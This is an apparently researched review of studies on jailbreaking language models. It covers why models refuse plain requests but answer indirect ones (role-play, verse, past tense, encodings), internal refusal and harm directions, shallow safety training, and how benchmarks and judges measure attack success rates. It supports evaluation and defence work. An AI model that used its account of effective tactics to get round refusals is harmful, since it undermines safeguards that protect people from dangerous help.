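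Length alone has no consistent effect. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, with up to 200,000 tokens of additional text. Some was relevant to the task and some was random. At the same length, some models refused more often and others less often. The content of the earlier text therefore seems to matter more than its length.

The advantage of conversation may also depend on the type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) reports tests of AI agents that can make payments. One technique succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. The other six categories combined succeeded in 18 of about 34,000 multi-turn attempts and 9 of about 36,000 single-turn attempts. These tests counted unauthorised payments instead of harmful answers, so the pattern may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks. In Cisco's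 open-weight study, all five strategies had similar success rates, so no single strategy accounts for the gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks.

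## Why do models refuse a plain request and answer an indirect one?

Researchers usually give two explanations. The first is that developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and an indirect request can make those aims conflict. The second is that refusal training covers far fewer kinds of language than the model can interpret. Both explanations have some experimental support. Studies of open-weight models have also found that a model's internal activity can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it.

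### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Both explanations come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the conflict between aims "competing objectives". Suppose a user asks for a piece of work with detailed requirements, and a complete version would contain harmful material. Training to follow instructions favours completing the work, while refusal training favours declining. If the instruction training has the stronger effect, the model starts the work. Its training to predict text then favours continuing, because refusals rarely appear halfway through a document.

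"Mismatched generalisation" is a gap in what refusal training covers. Suppose all the harmful requests in a model's refusal training are in plain modern prose, and a user writes one in the style of an old legal document. Pre-training included many such documents, so the model can follow the request, but it was never trained to refuse requests in that style. It complies because the request never triggers refusal, not because something else outweighs refusal. A single prompt can exploit both weaknesses, and Galisai and colleagues designed their rewrites to do so.

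Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 jailbreak methods and labelled the answers by hand. To check for competing objectives, they changed or reversed the instruction meant to create the conflict in two of the methods. GPT-4's harmful answers to 32 harmful requests fell from seven to two for one method and from eight to none for the other. The numbers are small, and the researchers describe their evidence as indirect because the companies had not published the models' weights or training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and the causes "insufficiently understood".

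*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence for mismatched generalisation. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B answered 10.44% of prose requests harmfully and 46.92% of the same requests in verse. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, the researchers removed poetic features from the poems and added them to the prose. No single feature accounted for the effect. Adding rhyme turned seven refusals into harmful answers, but all seven rhyming versions had also lost the explicit harmful words. Restoring explicit words to the poems changed the outcomes, which suggests that the model's refusals depend partly on familiar vocabulary.

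Sorokoletova and colleagues also recorded the model's attention, which is the weight it gave each part of the prompt as it wrote. Using these records, a simple classifier distinguished verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but harmful answers from safe ones only about 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model detects the literary form but doesn't connect it to detecting harm. Some of the measurements track attention to figurative language and punctuation, which differ between verse and prose anyway, so the 98.5% is less striking. The study also covers only one model, and the safety signal may lie outside attention.

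### How refusal is represented inside a model

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a pattern of change across those numbers, and the activations for one request may lie further along it than those for another. Researchers look for directions by comparing activations for different kinds of requests, then strengthen or suppress a direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

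*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found that in each model, one direction in its internal activations largely controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction strengthened, for example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. If refusal depends on this one direction, any wording that activates it only weakly may be enough to get an answer.

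Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified several independent ones in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these refusals typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

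Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect in all three models Joad and colleagues tested, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that different directions changed the reason a model gave for refusing. The original claim of a single direction was therefore too simple, but a few internal signals still seem to have a great deal of control over whether a model refuses.

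### Harm without refusal

A model's internal signal that a request is harmful can be separate from its signal to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at two points in the input: the end of the user's request, and the end of the formatting markers that software adds after it. Activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model would refuse it at the second. Harmful requests that the model accepted therefore resembled other harmful requests at the first point but resembled accepted requests at the second.

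To check that the harm and refusal signals were different, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal usually did not. The harm signal also persisted under some jailbreaks, which means a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. On persuasive prompts that had worked against Qwen2, a detector based on the model's own harm signal classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

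Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that jailbreaks affect a model's harm and refusal signals in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, role-play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Automated rewriting suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. The role-play result fits the competing objectives explanation, since the request still registers as harmful, and the code result fits mismatched generalisation. Neither explanation easily accounts for the automated rewrites, where the models complied despite an active refusal signal.

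The harm signal often returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues measured activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and found strong harm and refusal signals for both role-play and rewritten requests. They argue that the model was already committed to answering by then. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's harm signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signals show that a model's activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but not that the model understands why the text is harmful.

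The two signals also seem to come from different stages of training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and their instruction-tuned versions produce a stronger refusal signal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the published intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B to follow its training. By the end of pre-training, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete, but only a weak precursor of its refusal direction had formed.

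Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the models' internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests to see what influenced refusal. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow harm cue and made little use of the broader moral content that influenced the model's judgments of right and wrong. A reworded request could plausibly lack that cue even when the model represents the request's moral content. But Llama-3.1-8B appeared to use broader moral content when refusing, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

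A similar separation between detecting harm and refusing may help explain why refusals are less reliable in some languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that English and several Indian languages shared a harm signal in its middle layers, though the signal was stronger in English. The change that produced a refusal came later and was almost unrelated to the harm signal. A request can therefore register as harmful in all of these languages but be refused more often in some than in others.

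Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by strengthening the harm signal, but *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that even a very large increase in harm recognition produced no additional refusals. These results may be compatible, because the second experiment tested recognition without the parts of the model that carry out refusal. Harm recognition may normally trigger refusal through those parts, but not when they are inactive.

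### The first words of an answer

Refusal training seems to change the beginning of an answer much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how differently the two versions of a model predicted each token of an answer. At each position, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. It is zero when the models agree. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

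About 96% of Llama-2-7B's answers to the harmful requests began with one of two stock refusal phrases, and nearly 97% of Gemma's began with a single phrase. The base models, which had no refusal training, answered 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests harmfully. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal, these rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to more than 50% when their answers already began with harmful content.

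Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly changes a model's first few words because of the examples and rewards it uses. People writing example answers don't naturally begin to help with a crime and then stop to refuse. A model trained with rewards on its own answers soon refuses from the first word, so it rarely produces a half-finished harmful answer that could be penalised. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal under all the common methods because they influence every later token. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related theorem that training leaves the model's later predictions close to those of the base model.

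This could help explain why indirect prompting works. A model asked for literary commentary naturally begins its reply like a commentary, and once it has written a few such words, refusal training has little influence over what follows. Qi and colleagues didn't test indirect prompts of this kind, but in Chua and colleagues' experiments the refusal signal returned late, which fits the idea.

Refusal training can change more than the early words of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and the changes from training spread across the whole assessment. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evidence fits shallow refusal training in selected models, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

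### Should more capable models resist better?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt predicted that scale alone would not solve the problem, because a larger model still has competing objectives and understands more forms of language, which gives refusal training more to cover. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand requests written in a standard computer encoding and gave harmful answers to only 3% of them. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. But role-play attacks worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so greater capability, or the training that came with it, also removed some weaknesses.

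Arditi and colleagues list results for two older open-weight families that allow a comparison by size. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and attacks that a language model wrote and refined for each request.

| Model | Direct | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 |
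| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

Larger Qwen models were more vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks, but not to model-written ones. Size made no consistent difference for Llama-2. Vulnerability differed far more between the two families than within either, which suggests that a developer's choices matter more than size. Llama-2's default instructions, which include explicit safety guidelines, may account for part of the difference between families. Size also didn't reliably predict how well models resisted requests written in verse.

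### Does training on one form protect against others?

If refusal training fails because it covers too few forms of language, training on one more form should help mainly with that form. Claude v1.3 is an early example. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and role-play attacks that often worked on GPT-4 almost always failed on Claude. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it may have learned to refuse the format regardless of whether the request was harmful. Other methods still worked, and at least one succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

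In more recent experiments, training protected models against a wider range of attacks. *Snare* (2026) trained models against machine-optimised text and then tested them on other attacks. The average ASR fell from 38% to 4% for hand-written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for attacks based on linguistic changes, and from 17% to 6% for model-written ones. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a defence that blocked an average of 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone. Adding hand-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised text to the training raised this only to 96.58%.

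These results count against a strict version of mismatched generalisation, in which a model can't refuse a form that it never saw in training. They fit the research on internal signals better. If a reworded request still triggers the model's internal signal for harm, training may only need to strengthen the link between that signal and refusal. However, average results can hide poor protection against particular attacks. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that protection varied significantly between styles of attack. Studies that train and test on the same form, such as *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), can't show whether refusal carries over to new forms.

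### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning could give a model time to work out the purpose of an indirect request, or it could make the model focus more on completing the task. The test results described above are mixed. Reasoning helped Grok 4.1 Fast resist jailbreaks, but OpenAI's first reasoning models were still easy to jailbreak.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied moderate-sized open-weight reasoning models and found that a model's activations at the start of its reasoning already strongly predicted whether it would refuse or comply. This suggests that the models did little real deliberation about safety. Larger models may behave differently.

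*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with weak safety training, the refusal signal stayed strong during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. This is compatible with the previous finding if a model's eventual compliance can be predicted early, even while its refusal signal is still high. But the outcome isn't always fixed at the start. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests of gpt-oss-20b, changes to the model's written reasoning could push it towards either refusing or complying.

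## How is the rise in harmful output measured?

The rise in ASR is the difference between two rates, both of which depend on which goals the researchers chose, how they set up the model, who judged the answers and how many attempts they made at each goal. In three studies, models gave harmful answers to plain requests from AILuminate about 4%, 8% and 20% of the time.

### Choosing the harmful goals

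A test needs a list of requests that a model should refuse, and many such lists exist. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, only 12 of them had been used to evaluate leading models.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 tasks in *HarmBench*, a widely used set, after having GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies. The tasks would break laws or widely held norms. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 include an image. The text tasks are 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests with background material, such as a profile of a particular person. A search engine could already answer many of the simpler requests, but would be little help with a task tied to specific material.

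Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench*, a smaller set of 100 harmful goals in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55 of the goals and took 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, so results on JailbreakBench and HarmBench aren't fully independent. Each goal has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, a goal about running a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. If a model refuses both, its attack success rate (ASR) may be low because it avoids the whole topic.

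AILuminate covers 12 categories of harm. Its prompts imitate both naive users and users with technical knowledge (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). MLCommons publishes a practice set and keeps the official test set hidden, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes 1,010 prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, which experienced testers wrote to get past a model's refusals. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, but none has a plainly worded harmful version. Researchers can therefore use the prompts to compare models under attack, but not to measure how much the attacks raise harmful output.

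FORTRESS also doesn't report an ASR. Each prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the answer reveals. The answer's score is the percentage of these questions that at least two of three judges answer with yes. An average score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer revealed a fifth of what the questions covered.

### One name, several tests

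Two tests called HarmBench can measure different things. One is part of HELM, a collection of tests that Stanford University maintains. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page by a Stanford lab, explains that HELM's version sends 400 of the goals as written and judges the answers with its own classifier. The original test wraps the goals in attack methods (16 according to AIMS, 18 according to Mazeika and colleagues) and uses a different classifier.

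A HarmBench score from HELM reflects direct requests, while a score from the original test reflects jailbreaks. The two tests also use different judges, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't reliably measure the rise in harmful output. AIMS marks the HELM version as saturated, which usually means top models' scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart. A model could score almost perfectly on that version and still fail often when someone disguises the same harmful goals.

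At least three tests use the FORTRESS name. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) is a separate set of 1,235 prompts that varies the language (English or Korean) and the setting (American or Korean) to measure how much each affects safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that includes the company's own version, FORTRESS-AA.

### Setting up the model

Before sending any prompts, researchers fix the model's settings. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the maximum answer length, and the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives essentially the same answer to a given prompt every time.

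Mazeika and colleagues generate answers by always choosing the most likely next token, and they cap each answer at 512 tokens. They found that changing the cap alone could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under an older scoring method that checked for particular phrases. Earlier papers had no standard cap and used at least nine different test designs, which made their results very hard to compare.

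Closed and open-weight models are also difficult to test on equal terms. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This imitates how a determined attacker would use each kind. However, a closed model's score includes the effect of any filters its maker has added, so a difference in scores may not come from refusal training.

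Scoring rules can favour filters too. On FORTRESS, Scale AI gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero and doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A service that blocked everything would get the best possible score for both safety and usefulness.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends 200 harmful goals to a hypothetical model, once directly and once indirectly, with the same settings. A judge labels each answer harmful or safe. Real judges make mistakes, but this example assumes none. The table shows how many goals received each pair of labels.

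| | Indirect answer harmful | Indirect answer safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer harmful | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Direct answer safe | 65 | 127 | 192 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The attack success rate is 4% (8/200) for direct requests and 35% (70/200) for indirect ones, a rise of 31 percentage points. The indirect rate is 8.75 times the direct rate.

The rise is a net figure. Under indirect prompting, the model's answers changed from harmless to harmful for 65 goals and from harmful to harmless for three, for a net rise of 62 goals, or 31% of the 200. A change from harmful to harmless can happen by chance if the model's answers vary from one try to the next. Goel and colleagues suggest that an elaborate prompt may also confuse a model into giving a harmless answer.

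### How certain is the rise?

The 200 goals are a sample of all the harmful requests that people might send, and a different 200 would give somewhat different rates. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the researcher drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In the example, Wilson's standard formula gives intervals of about 2% to 8% for direct requests and 29% to 42% for indirect ones. The interval for the rise is about 24 to 38 percentage points.

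Intervals can also keep readers from overinterpreting small differences. On the FORTRESS leaderboard in December 2026, Scale AI gave the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro a risk score of 18.65, plus or minus 1.76, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 19.48, plus or minus 2.17. The gap of 0.83 is smaller than either margin, so these scores give little reason to call either model safer.

Because each goal in the worked example has both a direct and an indirect result, the researcher can use McNemar's test, a test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the 68 goals whose result changed, leaving out the 132 whose result stayed the same. If indirect prompting made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (65 − 3)² / (65 + 3), or about 56.5, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. A split at least as uneven as 65 to 3 would happen by chance less than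 once in a quadrillion tests.

A smaller rise could easily be due to chance. If ten goals had become harmful and four had become safe, the rise would be three points. A split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if indirect prompting had no effect.

Readers can run this test only if the researchers publish the result for each goal, because the totals don't show how many results changed in each direction. Even a very convincing result rules out only chance, not poorly chosen goals or errors by the judge.

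### Points and ratios

Suppose a second invented model gives harmful answers to 20% of direct requests and 60% of indirect ones. The rise is 40 points, compared with 31 for the first model, so the second model looks worse by that measure. It looks better by the ratio, which is only 3, compared with 8.75 for the first. Neither measure shows that the second model gives more harmful answers to both kinds of request.

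Ratios are unstable when the direct rate is low. If the first model had given four harmful answers to direct requests instead of eight, its ratio would have doubled to 17.5, while its rise would have gone only from 31 to 33 points. A difference of four answers could easily be due to chance. The starting rate also limits the rise, to at most 96 points for the first model and 80 for the second. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the rise if a study reports the direct and indirect rates.

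### Counting repeated attempts

An attacker whose request fails can send it again. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 4% chance per try, counting a request as successful if any of 25 tries works would raise the attack success rate (ASR) from 4% to about 64%, without any change to the model or the requests.

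That calculation assumes every goal has the same 4% chance. Suppose instead that 8 of the 200 goals succeed every time and the other 192 never do. The average is still 4%, but more tries won't make any other goals succeed. Real models probably fall between these extremes, so for independent tries the formula gives an upper limit.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study, GPT-4o's rate of harmful output rose from 1% with one direct try per request to 88% with 20 past-tense tries. Twenty independent direct tries would have raised the 1% to about 18% at most. Even if the true rate for one direct try were 5%, which a sample of 100 requests can't rule out, 20 tries would raise it to at most 64%. Extra attempts alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole rise.

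In other studies, extra attempts may explain most of the measured rise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison in which two jailbreak methods had attack success rates of 89% and 31% on Llama 2 13B. The first rate was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 answers for each goal, and the second on a single answer. If a method had a 1% chance of succeeding at a goal on each try, it would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

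The first method varied settings such as temperature. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the ASR for a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the ASR for 49 tries rose as the settings made answers more varied. Many goals became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

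They then tested plain repetition on Llama 2 7B by sending each of 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study 50 times, undisguised and at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single try at the same requests and 88% for its most effective jailbreak, which got about 50 tries. That jailbreak's rise is 57 points over a single direct try but only about five over 50 direct tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point figure is approximate. Most of the other jailbreaks did worse than plain repetition on this model, with rates below 60%.

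A fair test gives direct and indirect requests the same number of tries, or at least reports how many each got. Chao and colleagues list the average number of queries next to each attack success rate. Three attacks on one defended version of Llama-2-7B averaged 25, 2,205 and 12.8 million queries. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products, measures weapons safeguards by the chance that they break within one attempt.

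Evaluators can also measure the attacker's effort instead of a success rate. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

### When two rates are comparable

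Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. One, "conceptual coherence", requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer is a similar mistake.

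Researchers have found that published studies often define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. Recalculating the rates later is often impossible unless very detailed records were kept. The researchers recommend stating exactly what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker knows and may do.

The other condition is "measurement validity", which means that each rate must measure what the researchers say it does. This condition fails if a judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than another's, or if the goals listed as harmful aren't harmful. The 160 goals in the repetition experiment include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten goals about political activities against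 OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

This problem also affects the paper's own 83% attack success rate (ASR), since some of the successes were answers to questions a model had no reason to refuse. The result is good evidence that repetition can inflate an ASR, but weaker evidence about how often Llama 2 7B gives dangerous help.

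Cisco's comparison of single messages with conversations fails the first condition because the two parts of the test used different goals and different numbers of attempts. Galisai and colleagues' test of literary rewriting does much better. They took both sets of requests from AILuminate and counted single answers, so the test's validity depends mostly on the judges and on whether the rewriting preserved each goal.

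### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark attempts to standardise this kind of measurement. Goel and colleagues started with 1,200 AILuminate prompts and used software to turn each into several attack prompts, using at least 19 tactics. The judge saw the original request with each answer and labelled the answer either safe or harmful. The Resilience Gap, the drop in the share of safe answers, therefore equals the rise in ASR, averaged over the tactics.

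The first results came out in October 2025 as version 0.5, which covered 39 open-weight text models that MLCommons didn't name. On average, the share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a drop of 19.81 percentage points before rounding. Every model's score fell, and 35 models got a lower grade, with 29 dropping by one grade and six by two.

Each grade is based on the model's rate of harmful answers divided by that of a reference model, so the same gap can lower one model's grade and leave another's unchanged. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good", from 1.5 to 3 a "Fair", and 3 or more a "Poor". If the reference model's rate were 15%, for example, a model that went from 20% to 40% would drop from Good to Fair. A model that went from 24% to 44% would have the same 20-point gap but stay at Fair.

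The share of harmful answers rose most for hate speech, by 25.7 percentage points, and least for sexual content, by 6.4. But sexual content still had the highest rate under attack, at 47%, because the models had already given harmful answers to about 41% of the plain requests in that category.

The average rise of about 20 points in the MLCommons test is far below the 51 points that Galisai and colleagues found, even though both studies took their harmful goals from AILuminate. About half of the difference comes from the starting rates. The models in the MLCommons test gave harmful answers to 20.1% of direct requests, compared with 3.84% in the other study. Under attack, the rates were 39.9% and 55.1%, which are much closer together than the two rises.

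The starting rates may differ partly because the studies tested different models. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models, chosen largely because they were easy to run, while Galisai and colleagues included many leading closed models, which tend to refuse plain requests reliably. The studies also used different judges. In a check on 921 items, the MLCommons judge marked 29.7% of safe answers as harmful and 17.1% of harmful answers as safe. If its error rates were similar in both conditions, the errors would have shrunk the measured gap between them.

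The choice of tactics probably explains much of the difference under attack. MLCommons gives every tactic equal weight. Its two strongest tactics had a large effect and its weakest had almost none, so the weak ones lower the average. Galisai and colleagues used only five styles, building on methods the same group had already found effective. Even their weakest style raised harmful output by 33 points, more than the average Resilience Gap. Adding or removing tactics could therefore make a benchmark's gap larger or smaller. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend critically on the choice of tactics.

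Averaging also makes the gap a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. An attacker who tried every tactic on a goal would need only one to work, and the share of goals with at least one success is probably well above 39.9%. Goel and colleagues say this is part of the reason version 0.5 isn't meant to assess risk.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more languages and public leaderboards. In June 2026, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* was still the official results page, and its models were anonymous. Version 1.0 doesn't appear to have come out by early December. Nobody can yet use the Resilience Gap to choose between named models, and MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

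## Can the judges that score the answers be trusted?

The best judges are accurate enough to confirm a large rise in harmful output, but judges disagree so much that an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without a check against human labels. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models score the same 900 answers. The share each model counted as harmful ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

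### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases. It usually searches for apologies and refusals, and counts any answer without one as harmful. Chao and colleagues found that this method agreed with experts on only 56% of answers, while the best language models agreed on more than 90%. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), phrase matching marked 53.2% of harmless answers as harmful, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. Text matching can also miss unsafe answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one such program missed most of them, labelling fewer than 1% of all answers unsafe.

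Researchers usually check other judges against human judges, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree. Two experts who labelled 700 answers for *GuidedBench* (2025) agreed on 93.43% of them. Bin Safi's volunteers, who sorted answers into six categories, agreed on 85.0% in one small sample and 78.9% in another.

Labelling rules differ too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's leaderboard, is stricter. For technical requests, an answer had to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy.

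A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned only to score answers. HarmBench's classifier, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. Other researchers give a general-purpose model written instructions, which may ask for a single verdict or break the task into steps. The StrongREJECT judge checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Another judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each.

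*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 answers that people had labelled. JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. Judges prompted for one overall verdict did worse. The same team built JADES and this set of answers, which might have favoured JADES, but it also came first on a second set built by a competing judge's creators.

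### How errors change the measured rise

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful answers that a judge marks harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks harmful. Precision is the share of answers marked harmful that really are harmful.

Accuracy, the share of answers that the judge labels correctly, can be misleading when one kind of answer is rare. In Mu's second set, only 73 of 330 answers were harmful, so a judge that labeled every answer harmless would have been 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate on this set, but its precision was only 64.7%, meaning that about a third of the answers it labeled harmful were harmless.

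Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the ASR that a study should expect to measure with one answer per goal:

expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The worked example above had true rates of 4% for direct requests and 35% for indirect ones. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1:

- Direct requests: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 96% = 13.2%
- Indirect requests: 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 65% = 38.0%

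The measured rise is 24.8 percentage points, while the true rise is 31. The ratio is much less accurate, measured at 2.9 when the true value is 8.75. False positives cause most of the error in the ratio, because they account for 9.6 of the 13.2 points in the measured direct rate.

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the measured rise equals the true rise multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which is 0.8 here. This factor can't exceed 1, so a judge with the same error rates for direct and indirect requests can understate the rise. Apart from chance variation, a judge can overstate it only if its error rates differ between the two types of request.

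### When error rates differ

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more harmful than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful answers to 50% of requests, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected attack success rate (ASR) is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers (TPR) and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones (FPR), compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

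Judges can make more errors on some models' answers than on others'. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Song and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1-mini judge agreed especially poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for each of these models.

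A judge's error rate also depends on the subject. In a check of 400 answers, the leaderboard's judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. False positives were rare. Without them, a true jailbreak success rate of 60% would be measured as about 40% in biology and 53% in cybersecurity.

To measure the rise in ASR, a judge must above all score answers to direct and indirect requests by the same standard. Bin Safi found that small language models used as judges often missed harm in answers to indirect requests. Llama-3.1-8B counted as harmful only three of the 45 answers to past-tense requests that a stronger judge had counted as harmful, and none of the 26 answers to fictional requests. A study that relied on such a judge could miss most of the rise.

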